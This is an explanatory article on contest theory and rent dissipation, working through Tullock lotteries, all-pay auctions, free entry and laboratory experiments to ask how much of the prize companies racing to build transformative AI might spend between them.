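# Contest theory and rent dissipation in races for transformative AI

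## What is a contest, and what does rent dissipation mean?

Contest theory is a branch of economics that studies rivals who spend money, time or effort to win a prize and cannot recover what they spent if they lose. Lobbying campaigns, lawsuits, elections and research races all fit the description. The theory's central question is how much of the prize's value the rivals use up between them in trying to win it. Economists have lately put that question to the companies racing to build transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. (Some writers speak instead of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

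### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are racing to develop a technology worth $100 billion to whichever gets there first. The loser gets nothing back. Firm A spends $30 billion, firm B spends $20 billion, and A wins. A gains $70 billion and B loses $20 billion, so together they keep $50 billion of the $100 billion prize. They spent the other $50 billion on engineers, chips and electricity.

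The **prize**, usually written V, is the 100. It is what winning is worth to the winner in present value (future income marked down for the wait). V includes only the winner's private value, so it would be 100 whether the technology was worth another 1,000 to everybody else or did them harm.

A prize of this kind is also a **rent**, which in economics means income above the amount needed to attract resources to an activity. If the technology brings in 160, and 60 covers the cost of running it plus an ordinary return on the capital, the remaining 100 is rent. Rent usually comes from a monopoly, often a temporary one.

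A firm should decide how much to spend based on its **stake**, the difference between what it gets by winning and what it gets by losing. In the simple case, the stake is 100 minus 0. If B already owns a business worth 40 that it will keep if it wins but lose to A's technology otherwise, its stake is 140, more than the prize itself. If B has no existing business but the loser can earn 30 by copying the winner, the stake is 70.

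The **contest success function** is the rule that turns everyone's spending into each contestant's chance of winning or share of the prize. One such rule works like a lottery in which each dollar buys a ticket, so if A spends 30 and B spends 20, A has a 60 percent chance. Under another, the highest spender wins for certain, so A's chance is 100 percent. An intermediate rule compares the squares of each firm's spending, 900 against 400, which gives A a 69 percent chance. The exponent, here 2, is the contest's **decisiveness**, written r, and it sets how strongly a spending advantage raises the odds of winning.

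The **dissipation rate** is total spending by all contestants divided by the prize. Here it is 50 divided by 100, or one half. At a rate of 1, called full dissipation, the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth. The winner can still come out well ahead. If A and B had each spent 50, the winner would have gained 50 and the loser would have lost 50, leaving the pair with no net gain. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean the spending was wasted, because the rate compares spending only with the private prize and leaves out any benefit to other people.

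### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of a puzzle about monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers pay it and others go without. Economists used to count only the loss from customers who went without, called the deadweight loss. They treated the extra money from those who paid as a transfer to the monopolist. By this measure, monopoly seemed to do little harm. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* recounts that in the 1950s Arnold Harberger estimated the loss in the United States at about 0.1 percent of gross national product (GNP).

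Many studies had found very small costs for practices that economists normally deplore. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Gordon Tullock argued that these studies had left out the cost of competing for the transfer. Theft is the simplest example. Society loses the burglar's time and whatever the neighbours spend on locks, even though the stolen money still exists. In *The Cost of Transfers* (1971), Tullock extended the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war.

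Anne Krueger coined the term "rent seeking" in 1974 to describe how firms competed for import licences. Her paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, does not list Tullock among its references. India gave out licences for imported materials in proportion to factory capacity, so a firm with idle machines could still profit by adding more. Elsewhere, importers sought licences by travelling to the capital or hiring officials' relatives. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison 2012) reduces the concept to transfers that become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

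Krueger estimated that rents were worth 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of Turkey's GNP in 1968. These are estimates of the prizes, not of what people spent to win them. In her model, workers leave farming to chase licences until the average return is no better than a farm wage, and the cost of the chase then equals the value of the rents. Krueger stated that this result depends on open competition for the licences. As Henderson, the editor of an economics encyclopedia, points out, she did not try to estimate what share of the rents the competitors used up.

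Richard Posner made the same step an explicit assumption in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), a working paper that became a journal article in 1975. He assumed that firms compete to become monopolists. They keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of having the monopoly, and their expected profit is zero, so their combined spending equals the whole rent. In Posner's example, ten firms have an equal chance at a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner ends up $900,000 ahead, but the total cost is still $1 million.

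The example also suggested to Posner why nobody had noticed the cost. The losers bear most of it, through failed lobbying campaigns or unsuccessful applications for bank charters. Anyone who looks only at the winner's accounts will see a large profit and conclude that little was spent. Judging an AI race by the winning company's finances would lead to the same mistake.

Taking Harberger's deadweight loss of 0.1 percent of GNP as given, Posner calculated that competition to become a monopolist would cost a further 3.3 percent, around thirty times as much. He then said that the estimate could not be taken seriously. Harberger had identified monopolies by their unusually high profits, but if Posner's assumption was right, the cost of winning a monopoly should already have used up those profits. So the calculation shows how much the assumption matters but gives no evidence that it holds. Posner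 defended it only as a standard assumption in economics that seemed reasonable until better evidence turned up.

Two of Posner's qualifications bear on AI. He assumed that the prices of the inputs to the competition do not rise as firms buy more of them. If they do rise, part of the spending becomes extra income for the suppliers of scarce inputs, and the cost to society is smaller than what the contestants spend. Advanced chips and experienced AI researchers seem to be inputs of this kind. Posner also made an exception for cases where an ordinary market would produce too little of something. In those cases, the prospect of a monopoly may attract resources that should be there anyway, which he took to be the economic case for patents. A research race might create something new, unlike a contest for an import licence, so this exception applies far more strongly to AI than to most of what the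 early rent-seeking literature studied.

Then in 1980 Tullock showed that full dissipation, which had been a premise, was only one of several possible results. In his contest, spending buys a chance of winning, and each contestant chooses the amount that maximizes its expected profit, given what the others spend. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) works through the standard version. In the lottery case, two equal rivals together spend half the prize, and ten together spend 90 percent of it.

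Tullock also came to suspect that real rent seeking was smaller than the theory implied. He gave two political explanations, which Hillman and Ursprung endorse. Voters punish favours they can see, so politicians hand out smaller and better hidden ones, and each member of an interest group leaves the lobbying to the others. Neither explanation applies much to a company racing for its own profit, so modest spending on lobbying is weak evidence that spending on AI will be modest too.

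### Three ways to model a race

Most formal work on races uses one of three kinds of model, and they amount to different claims about what an AI race is.

In a **Tullock contest**, a contestant's chance of winning is its spending to the power r, divided by the sum of all contestants' spending to the power r. Modeled this way, an AI race is a lottery in which a laboratory that spends more has better odds, but a smaller one can still have the key idea. The same formula can also describe each firm's share of the profits in a market that rivals divide. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses it that way in the leading example of its model of two firms developing a dangerous technology.

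In an **all-pay auction**, everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder takes the prize, so luck plays no part in picking the winner. A contestant may still be unsure whether it will win, but only because it does not know what its rivals will spend. The AI race would work this way if the company with the most computing power always ended up with the best model. A company that fell one percent short would then have spent nearly as much as the winner for nothing. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) contrasts all-pay auctions with Tullock contests in the same way and notes that the element of chance in a Tullock contest can leave contestants with some of the prize even when competition is extreme. As r grows without limit, a Tullock contest turns into an all-pay auction.

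A **patent race** adds time to the contest. Research spending brings an uncertain discovery date forward, and the first firm to discover takes the prize. Suppose A's spending gives it a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough in any given month and B's gives it 2 percent. A then has about a 60 percent chance of being first, much as in the lottery, and the average wait is about 20 months. If both firms double their monthly chances, A's odds stay the same and the average wait falls to about 10 months. The extra effort doesn't change either firm's chance of winning, but it makes the technology arrive earlier, which neither the lottery nor the auction can represent. In the early patent-race models, from around 1980, each firm makes a single investment choice. In later models, firms watch each other's progress and respond.

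It isn't obvious which of these fits AI best, and recent papers mix them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) builds on the patent-race literature but awards the prize by a Tullock-style rule applied to arrival dates, so arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds but doesn't guarantee it the prize.

### Who is racing, and for what

The most obvious contestants are the laboratories that build the leading models. In Gan's model they compete for commercial leadership. A fair first list is the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, namely Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia, however, mainly sells chips to the others, so it gains whoever wins.

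The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), back the laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that every major hyperscaler was making the same huge bet at once because each expected only a handful of companies to dominate the market. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the same institution, models the AI investment boom as a contest for a few dominant positions.

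The two groups overlap, so adding up their spending can count the same money twice. Alphabet and Meta build their own models, while other hyperscalers have invested in laboratories that then pay them for computing. If a cloud company puts $10 billion into a laboratory and the laboratory spends it all on that company's data centres, adding the two sums gives $20 billion, although no more than $10 billion of real resources went into the race. A meaningful dissipation rate therefore requires deciding who the contestants are and counting each dollar once.

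States may also be contestants. Fudenberg and Koh note that their two firms could equally represent countries such as the United States and China. For a state, the prize would be strategic power, military or economic, more than monopoly profit. Contest theory can also be applied to prizes other than money. Hillman and Ursprung, for example, discuss politicians who spend their own fortunes for the status and power of office. Strategic power is harder to value than a company's profits, which analysts can at least try to forecast. It has no market price, so any estimate of V that includes it depends heavily on judgement.

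A company normally sets a research budget based on what the work will cost and what the product will earn. In a contest it also has to consider its rivals' spending, and combined spending can rise until it equals the value of the prize. The prize for an ordinary drug or chip design is small enough to keep that total within familiar amounts, but the prize for transformative AI might not be. If the winner stood to gain $20 trillion, Posner's assumption would imply $20 trillion of spending over the race, and Tullock's lottery between two equal rivals would imply $10 trillion. Even a dissipation rate of one-twentieth would imply $1 trillion.

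## When would rivals spend the full value of the prize?

Two rivals for a $20 trillion prize might together spend $10 trillion or the whole $20 trillion, depending mainly on the contest's decisiveness, r, which measures how reliably spending more leads to winning.

### What each rival spends in a Tullock contest

Take one of n equal contestants. It spends x and has no control over what the others spend. Write S for the others' combined weight in the lottery, which means taking what each of them spends, raising it to the power r and adding up the results. The contestant's expected profit is the prize times its chance of winning, minus its spending:

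expected profit = V · xʳ / (xʳ + S) − x

An extra dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the first term, so the contestant stops where the last dollar adds exactly one. In calculus terms, the derivative of the first term equals 1, which economists call the first-order condition:

V · r · xʳ⁻¹ · S / (xʳ + S)² = 1

All the contestants face the same problem, so suppose they all settle on the same x. Then S equals (n − 1)xʳ, and the bottom of the fraction is the square of nxʳ. Most of the powers of x cancel, leaving V · r(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1, or:

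spending per contestant = r(n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives total spending, and dividing that by V gives a dissipation rate of r(n − 1)/n.

With a prize of $100 billion, two firms and r = 1, each firm spends $25 billion, so together they spend half the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a profit of $25 billion. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own spending. If A raises its spending to $26 billion while B stays at $25 billion, A's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 50.98 percent, which adds about $0.98 billion to its expected prize but costs $1 billion. If A cuts its spending to $24 billion, it saves $1 billion but loses about $1.02 billion of expected prize.

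These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. Sheremeta (2013) notes in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* that the lottery has no other equilibrium. Both firms would be better off if each spent almost nothing instead of 25, since the odds would still be even and each would expect to keep nearly 50.

### How decisive does the contest have to be?

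For two equal rivals, the dissipation rate is r/2. If the prize is worth 100, each firm spends 37.5 at r = 1.5. At r = 2 each spends 50, so together they spend the full value of the prize and each firm's expected profit is zero. With n equal rivals, the rate reaches 1 when r = n/(n − 1).

At r = 3 the formula has each firm spending 75, for a total of 150, which is half as much again as the prize is worth. Tullock gave this apparent "over-dissipation" a good deal of attention, and it recurred in the literature on rent seeking. But no firm would willingly spend 75 for an even chance at 100, because it would lose 25 on average and could lose nothing by staying out. The first-order condition compares a budget only with slightly larger and slightly smaller ones, so it misses the option of spending zero.

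Staying out isn't stable either. If A spends nothing, B should cut its budget to almost nothing, and then A should come back in. So when r is above 2, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each firm picks a fixed budget.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) looked instead for an equilibrium in mixed strategies in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (their R is the r used here). In such an equilibrium, each contestant chooses its spending at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing its strategy. In one of their examples, two players compete for $3, may spend only whole dollars, and face r = 3. In equilibrium, each spends nothing one time in seven, $1 three times in seven and $2 three times in seven. Each spends about $1.29 on average, so together they spend about 86 percent of the prize.

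They also proved that two rivals never spend more than the prize on average, whatever the value of r. A player who spends nothing can't lose money, so neither player's expected profit in equilibrium can be negative. The two profits add up to the prize minus total spending, so total spending can't exceed the prize on average.

The expected dissipation rate in a symmetric equilibrium also has a lower bound of 1 − 2/Q, where Q is the value of the prize measured in the smallest units a player can spend. For a $3 prize and whole-dollar bids, the bound is only one third, but for a $100 billion prize and bids in millions, it is 99.998 percent. When players can spend any amount, dissipation is complete. In later work on the same problem, Ewerhart remarks that the earlier lack of a prediction here had led economists to restrict r for no good economic reason.

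So the dissipation rate climbs in a straight line until r = 2 and then stays at 1:

| Decisiveness (r) | Chance of winning for a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival | Expected total spending by two equal rivals, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 89% | 100% |
| No limit (all-pay auction) | 100% | 100% |

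Full dissipation can therefore occur even if the bigger spender would sometimes lose. It is enough that a firm spending twice as much as its rival would win four times out of five.

### The all-pay auction

Most popular arguments about AI spending rely on the bottom row of the table, so we derive it separately. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. The higher bidder wins, and both firms pay their bids.

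No fixed pair of bids is stable. If both firms bid 40, either could bid slightly more and turn an even chance of winning into a certainty. If A bids 60 and B bids less, B pays its bid and wins nothing, so it should either go just above 60 or drop to zero. If B drops to zero, A could win with a bid near zero, so A cuts its bid, and then B can profitably outbid it. If both bid 100, each expects to lose 50 and would do better to quit.

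The bidders can reach an equilibrium by bidding at random. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and B is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 100. If A bids 30, it wins 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings are 30, and it pays 30 whether or not it wins. Every other bid between 0 and 100 also gives A an expected profit of zero, and any higher bid loses money. A therefore can't do better than to randomize in the same way, and when A does, B can't do better either. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) prove in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that this is the only equilibrium for two equal bidders.

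The average bid is 50, so expected total spending is 100, the whole prize. That is an average over many imaginary repetitions of the race. In any single race the total could be anything from 0 to 200, and by symmetry it comes out above 100 half the time. It exceeds 150 one time in eight and falls below 50 equally often. (With a very large number of bidders, the share of races in which spending exceeds the prize is still about 44 percent.)

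This distinction is important because an AI race happens once. Two rational companies bidding for a prize worth $100 billion would spend a total of $150 billion or more in one race out of eight, so a total that high would be poor evidence that they were irrational. A total of $50 billion would be equally poor evidence that competition leaves most of the prize's value unspent.

The random bids in the full-information all-pay auction can represent firms that choose their budgets deliberately but differ slightly in how they value the prize. Amann and Leininger (1996) studied all-pay auctions in which each bidder privately knows its own valuation, and compared them with the full-information auction they approach as the private differences shrink. Suppose the prize is worth between 99 and 100 to each of two firms, with every value equally likely, and only the firm itself knows its value. In equilibrium,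 a firm with a value of 99.5 bids about 50 and a firm with a value of 99.9 bids about 90. Neither firm randomizes, but tiny differences in value change the bids so much that each firm's budget looks random to the other. Expected total spending is still above 99.

### What full dissipation requires

The results so far rest on several conditions, and a prediction that rivals will spend the full prize needs all of them:

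- The rivals are equal. If winning is worth 100 to one bidder and only 80 to the other, the stronger one can expect to keep 20.
- The contest is highly decisive, with r at 2 or above for two rivals.
- Everybody knows what the prize is worth, and it is worth the same to each of them.
- Nobody runs into a spending limit.
- The rivals are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit and would accept a fair coin flip for $50 billion.

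Private information can make a large difference when firms have more of it than in the last example. Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only that firm knows it. In equilibrium, a firm with value v bids v²/200, so a firm with a value of 80 bids 32. It wins 80 percent of the time, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 80 − 32 = 32. Across all possible values, the two firms together spend about 33 on average, half of the roughly 67 that the prize is worth to the average winner. They spend less because each faces a rival who might value the prize very little, rather than one who certainly values it at 100.

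Uncertainty that the firms share doesn't change the analysis if they are risk-neutral. If both think the prize is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, they will treat it as a prize of 100. But if two firms both believe a prize is worth 150, they will spend a combined 150 on average in an all-pay auction, even if the prize later turns out to be worth 100. The proof that rivals don't overspend on average applies to the value they expect, not the actual value. This is a big qualification for transformative AI, because nobody has seen the prize.

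Risk aversion usually reduces spending. In the all-pay equilibrium, a firm that bids 50 has an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 50. A risk-neutral firm is indifferent to that gamble, but a risk-averse one would refuse it, and a higher bid offers no more profit on average. Sheremeta describes lower spending as the standard theoretical result, and several experiments support it, though there is at least one theoretical counterexample. A taste for risk can increase spending, and the managers of an AI company might behave as if they had that taste if investors would absorb most of the loss.

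### Is the AGI race an all-pay auction?

According to a popular argument, rivals in the race for transformative AI must spend the full value of the prize. A common version uses the dollar auction, a classroom game in which the highest bidder gets a dollar but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Bidding often passes a dollar, because the player in second place would rather raise a little than pay for nothing. *The Dollar Auction & Economic Bubbles*, an essay on a personal blog, applies this to the companies building large language models. If the winner takes a market worth trillions, each company has good reason to invest heavily. Once a company has put in billions, it would lose that money by stopping, so it keeps going even as its odds get worse.

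The argument has two premises, that the winner takes everything and that losers can't get their money back. Both are also true of Tullock's lottery, in which two equal rivals together spend only half the prize. So the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that the highest spender always wins. Money already spent is also a weak reason to keep spending, because it is gone whether the company continues or not. A company that reasons clearly will consider only whether the next billion buys enough extra chance of winning. Past spending can still matter in races that unfold over time, because it may have left the company with less to do.

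The popular argument doesn't require a true all-pay auction, however. A decisiveness of 2 is enough if the other conditions hold, so the fact that luck plays some part in AI research doesn't refute the argument.

Spending may be highly decisive in AI (a high r) because, for a given training method, more computing power fairly predictably produces a better model. If most customers then switch to whichever model is slightly better, a small lead in spending could bring a large lead in profit.

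But laboratories don't all use the same methods, and good ideas can substitute for spending. Google was far richer than OpenAI in 2022, yet OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the current boom. This is only weak evidence against a high r, because the relevant comparison is how much each company was spending on language models, and a rich company may spend little on a technology it doesn't yet take seriously.

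Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, explain r as a measure of noise, with a higher r meaning less noise. Tullock's formula follows if each laboratory's result equals its spending multiplied by a random luck factor with a particular distribution, and the best result wins. At r = 2, a typical stroke of luck (one standard deviation) is worth a little less than a doubling of the budget. If ideas, talent and accidents commonly matter more than that, r is below 2 and two equal rivals should spend less than the full value of the prize. A single idea that let one laboratory match its rival with a third of the computing power would be a larger shock. Ideas that spread quickly to every laboratory, however, help them all equally and don't add noise.

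Recent models of the race, including Gan's, mostly leave room for chance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but can still lose. The modellers chose this assumption, so it doesn't show how the real race works.

Measuring r directly would require knowing what each rival spent and how often spending of that size won. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that for patent races, wars and lobbying, it can be impossible to collect data on effort, leaving only the outcomes visible. A race to AGI hasn't yet had an outcome either. There is therefore little support for the claim that it must consume the whole prize, although it could, and this would only require a laboratory with double its rival's budget to be about a four-to-one favourite.

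### How people behave in laboratory contests

All of this assumes that contestants calculate correctly. Economists have tested that assumption in laboratory contests, where they can set the prize and see what each contestant spends. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reviews this now extensive work.

In a typical experiment, volunteers in small groups each receive some money and decide how much of it to spend competing for a prize. A lottery weighted by their spending picks the winner, and they play again, often for dozens of rounds. In 1989, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt published the first experiment on a Tullock contest, in which pairs of subjects competed for $8. With r = 1, each subject would spend $2 in equilibrium. They spent $2.24 on average, so together a pair spent 56 percent of the prize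 rather than 50 percent.

Later experiments mostly found larger gaps. Of the 30 lottery experiments that Sheremeta collected, 28 found statistically significant overspending. Spending in the median experiment was 72 percent above the equilibrium, and the excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent among those 28.

These percentages compare spending with the equilibrium, not with the prize. Two rivals who each overspent by 72 percent would together spend 86 percent of the prize, which is still less than full dissipation. Sheremeta estimates that overspending would be only about 22 percent in a two-player contest where opponents change every round and each player starts with an amount equal to the prize, which implies total spending of about 61 percent of the prize. Larger groups overspend by more, and in several studies the average player lost money, so the group spent more than the prize.

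Simple error seems to explain much of this overspending. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium is 22.5 each. Some subjects had 60 to spend and others had 40. Neither limit should have mattered, since both are well above 22.5. But the subjects averaged 29.3 and 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 they would have averaged by choosing at random. The two studies that found no significant overspending had also given their subjects little room to overspend.

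Sheremeta warns that people with more money may simply be more willing to risk it. Chowdhury and Moffatt, in a comment also called *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, returned to the same 30 studies because researchers disagreed about how overspending changes with the amount players start with. Sheremeta had assumed that it rises in a straight line. A theory based on mistakes predicts that the rise flattens out, and another experiment had found that overspending rises and then falls.

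Mistakes also cost little. In the $100 billion example, a firm that doubles its spending from $25 billion to $50 billion while its rival stays at $25 billion still expects a profit of about $17 billion, down from $25 billion. A player who sees only wins and losses would need many rounds to notice the difference. When experimenters removed luck by dividing the prize in proportion to spending, people could see the consequences of their choices and spent closer to the equilibrium. That result may be relevant to AI companies if they end up sharing a market.

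Some people seem to want to win for its own sake. Sheremeta asked subjects to bid for a prize worth nothing, and more than 40 percent of them still paid something. Those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more when the prize was real money, although the correlation was modest (0.31). Some may have bid only because they thought the experimenter expected it. In another experiment, about two thirds of the subjects acted as though they cared about earning more than the others in their group, which also raises spending.

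People tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones, but this doesn't explain why two rivals overspend. In a two-player lottery, where each player has an even chance of winning, this tendency would cut each player's spending from 25 percent of the prize to about 13 percent, but players actually spend more than 25 percent.

The evidence on all-pay auctions is more mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues report that people overspend with more than two bidders but not necessarily with two, and that bids cluster at the high and low ends instead of spreading evenly. Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) tested both the lottery and the all-pay auction in *An experimental examination of rational rent seeking*, and found that the theory predicted behaviour well once they allowed for some mistakes and confusion. *An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction* reports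 that people often make bids that guarantee a loss. Repetition reduced the overspending, but bids matched the theory only when the experimenters combined repetition with active participation. In *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, subjects bid more aggressively when losers learned the winning bid, apparently because they regretted losing at a price they could have afforded.

Millner and Pratt also tested a contest with r between 2 and infinity, by running a second version of their $8 experiment with r = 3. They predicted that each player would spend $6, or 150 percent of the prize between the two. The players spent $3.34 each, or 84 percent of the prize in total. Baye and colleagues later recalculated the equilibrium and found that the correct prediction was between 97.5 and 100 percent. After they allowed for rounding in the payouts, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.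 The experiment therefore found slight overspending in the lottery and, if anything, slight underspending when r was 3.

It's hard to know how far these laboratory results apply to companies. Pairs of people who decide together spend about 25 percent less than individuals, which suggests that a board might spend less than a lone volunteer. Players who can talk to each other often agree to spend almost nothing, but competition law makes such agreements risky for firms. People also spend less when they have earned their starting money than when the experimenter has given it to them. A cloud company spending its own profits might therefore be more careful than a start-up spending its investors' money, though the laboratory result is weak evidence for this. Volunteers also get dozens of rounds in which to learn, and companies racing for AGI don't.

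Overconfidence is another possible explanation, and *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) cites earlier studies that documented it among entrepreneurs and chief executives. Its effect on spending depends on what people are overconfident about. If both firms in the $100 billion lottery wrongly believe that their own dollars count twice as much as their rival's, each thinks it is comfortably ahead and spends about $22 billion instead of $25 billion. If they instead overestimate the prize by half, each spends $37.5 billion.

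## How does the number of competitors change total spending?

When more firms join a lottery contest, each spends less but total spending rises. In an all-pay auction between two or more equal firms, expected total spending equals the value of the prize, regardless of how many compete. When rivals are unequal, adding a competitor can reduce total spending.

### Adding equal rivals

The table compares a lottery contest (r = 1) with an all-pay auction for a prize of $100 billion. In the lottery contest, each of n equal rivals spends (n − 1)V/n², where V is the prize. All figures are in billions of dollars.

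| Equal rivals | Lottery: each spends | Lottery: each expects to earn | Lottery: total spending | All-pay auction: each spends on average | All-pay auction: expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Each rival in the lottery spends less as more rivals enter, because a dollar shifts the odds less when the others' combined spending is larger. Total spending still rises, but the first few entrants add the most. The second raises the total from almost nothing to 50 and the third adds about 17, while going from five rivals to ten adds only 10. If two of ten equal laboratories merged into a company no stronger than the rest, total spending would fall by only about 1.

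More competitors can also make up for low decisiveness. At r = 1.25, two rivals together spend 62.5 percent of the prize, and five spend all of it. But at r = 0.5, total spending never reaches half the prize, however many compete.

*Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) shows that the number of bidders in an all-pay auction doesn't change expected total spending. When n equal bidders compete for a prize worth V, each spends V/n on average, so the expected total is always V. Extra bidders mostly add small bids. With ten bidders and a prize worth 100, each has a 60 percent chance of bidding less than 1. The winner spends about 53 on average, and the nine losers together spend about 47.

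Baye and colleagues later found that three or more equal bidders have infinitely many equilibria. In one of them, two firms always bid, while the third bids nothing half the time and more than 25 otherwise. Expected total spending equals the full prize in every equilibrium. So we can infer little about total spending from the number of laboratories in a race unless we also have some idea of r.

### Free entry

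The number of rivals can change. Suppose any firm can join the lottery by paying a fixed cost F, perhaps for a research team and a first cluster of chips, and then decides how much more to spend. With n firms, each expects to win V/n and spends (n − 1)V/n², which leaves it with V/n². Firms keep entering as long as this covers F, so entry stops at n = √(V/F).

With a prize of V = 100 and an entry cost of F = 4, five firms enter. Each expects to earn 4 from the contest, which just covers the entry cost, and a sixth firm would lower that to 2.8. The five firms spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entry, which together equal the whole prize. Counting only contest spending would miss a fifth of this dissipation.

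Spending doesn't always use up the whole prize, because the number of firms must be a whole number. If F is 20, two firms enter and together spend 50 on the contest and 40 on entry, so each keeps 5. If F is 30, a second firm would lose money, so one firm enters alone and keeps most of the prize.

Cornes and Hartley (2002) proved in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that when entry costs are small compared with the prize, firms together spend almost as much as the prize is worth, whether they decide to enter one after another or all at once. The split between entry and contest spending depends on the contest's decisiveness, r. For a prize of 100, with r = 1 and an entry cost of 0.01, a hundred firms spend a total of 99 on the contest and 1 on entry. With r = 0.5 and an entry cost of 1, fifty firms spend 49 on the contest and 50 on entry.

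Entry costs and contest spending are hard to tell apart in AI companies' accounts. A data centre is an entry cost if a company needs it to have a competitive model at all, and contest spending if the company builds it to get ahead of a rival, but both appear as capital expenditure. An estimate of dissipation should include both kinds of spending.

In an all-pay auction with a barrier to entry, total spending can fall as the number of competitors grows. Hillman and Samet considered a minimum bid. If the prize is worth 100 and bids below 10 don't count, two equal firms each stay out 10 percent of the time and together spend 99 on average. With a very large field, the average total falls to about 90, because there is now a 10 percent chance that everybody stays out and nobody wins the prize.

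Free entry can also push spending above the value of the prize if firms overestimate their chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* proves that more overconfidence always leads to more entrants. Suppose that, in the example with an entry cost of 4, every firm believes its own dollars count twice as much as any other firm's. Nine firms then enter instead of five. Each spends 16 on the contest, compared with about 10 if all nine were realistic. Including entry costs, total spending is 180, so each firm loses about 9 on average. Overconfident rivals can also drive out a firm that judges its own chances correctly.

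### Unequal rivals

Real laboratories aren't equal. Suppose winning is worth 100 to A but only 50 to B, perhaps because A has more customers to sell to. In a lottery, A spends 22.2 and B spends 11.1, for a total of 33.3, and A wins two times out of three. In an all-pay auction, A bids 25 on average and B bids 12.5, for a total of 37.5. B bids nothing half the time, and A wins three times out of four.

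| What winning is worth to each firm | Total spending in a lottery | Expected total in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 and 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 100, 50 and 50 | 40 | 36.2 to 37.5 |

Economists call this discouragement. B gets little for its money against a stronger rival, so it spends less, and then A doesn't need to spend as much either. In the lottery, B would have spent 12.5 and A 25 if each had faced a firm like itself. The effect is much larger in the all-pay auction, because there is less point in competing against a firm that will probably outspend you when money wins more reliably. If two firms both value the prize at 100, halving one firm's valuation cuts total spending by a third in the lottery and by more than 60 percent in the auction.

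Total spending also depends on why one rival is weaker. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both firms, but B's dollars are only half as effective, perhaps because it has to use worse chips. Cornes and Hartley's formula then gives a total of 44.4 in the lottery. B makes the same effective effort as before but pays twice as much for it, so both firms spend 22.2, and A still wins two times out of three. If B's dollars were only a tenth as effective, the total would fall to 16.5.

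Discouragement reduces total spending mainly when there is only one strong firm. If a second firm as strong as A joins the lottery, the two of them spend 50. B's first dollar would then buy a chance of winning worth exactly a dollar, so B has no reason to enter. The total is the same as if B didn't exist. Cornes and Hartley prove that the effect of inequality disappears once there are enough strong contestants. A long tail of weak AI laboratories should therefore make little difference to total spending. (Firms that fall behind during a race may drop out for similar reasons.)

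### Removing the strongest contestant

In an all-pay auction, two firms that each value the prize at 50 spend a total of 50 on average. If firm A, which values the prize at 100, joins them, the average total falls to 37.5 at most. Removing A from the three-firm contest would therefore raise average spending by at least a third.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, applied this to a politician who gives a favour to whichever lobbyist pays the most. To raise the most money, the politician may do best to exclude the lobbyist who values the favour most, because the others will compete harder if they are evenly matched. But if three lobbyists value the favour at 100, 50 and 40, excluding the strongest reduces total spending slightly, from 37.5 to 36.

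Gale and Stegeman (1994) argued in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* that the result depends on the politician having to reward the highest bidder. A politician who could instead require the strongest lobbyist to win by some margin would raise far more money than by excluding anyone. In the contest between lobbyists who value the prize at 100 and 50, a margin of just under 50 raises the expected total from 37.5 to almost 87.5, because the strong lobbyist adds the margin to its usual bid.

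Excluding the strongest contestant doesn't raise total spending in a lottery either, as Fang (2002) showed in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*. If three contestants value the prize at 100, 50 and 50, removing the strongest cuts total spending from 40 to 25.

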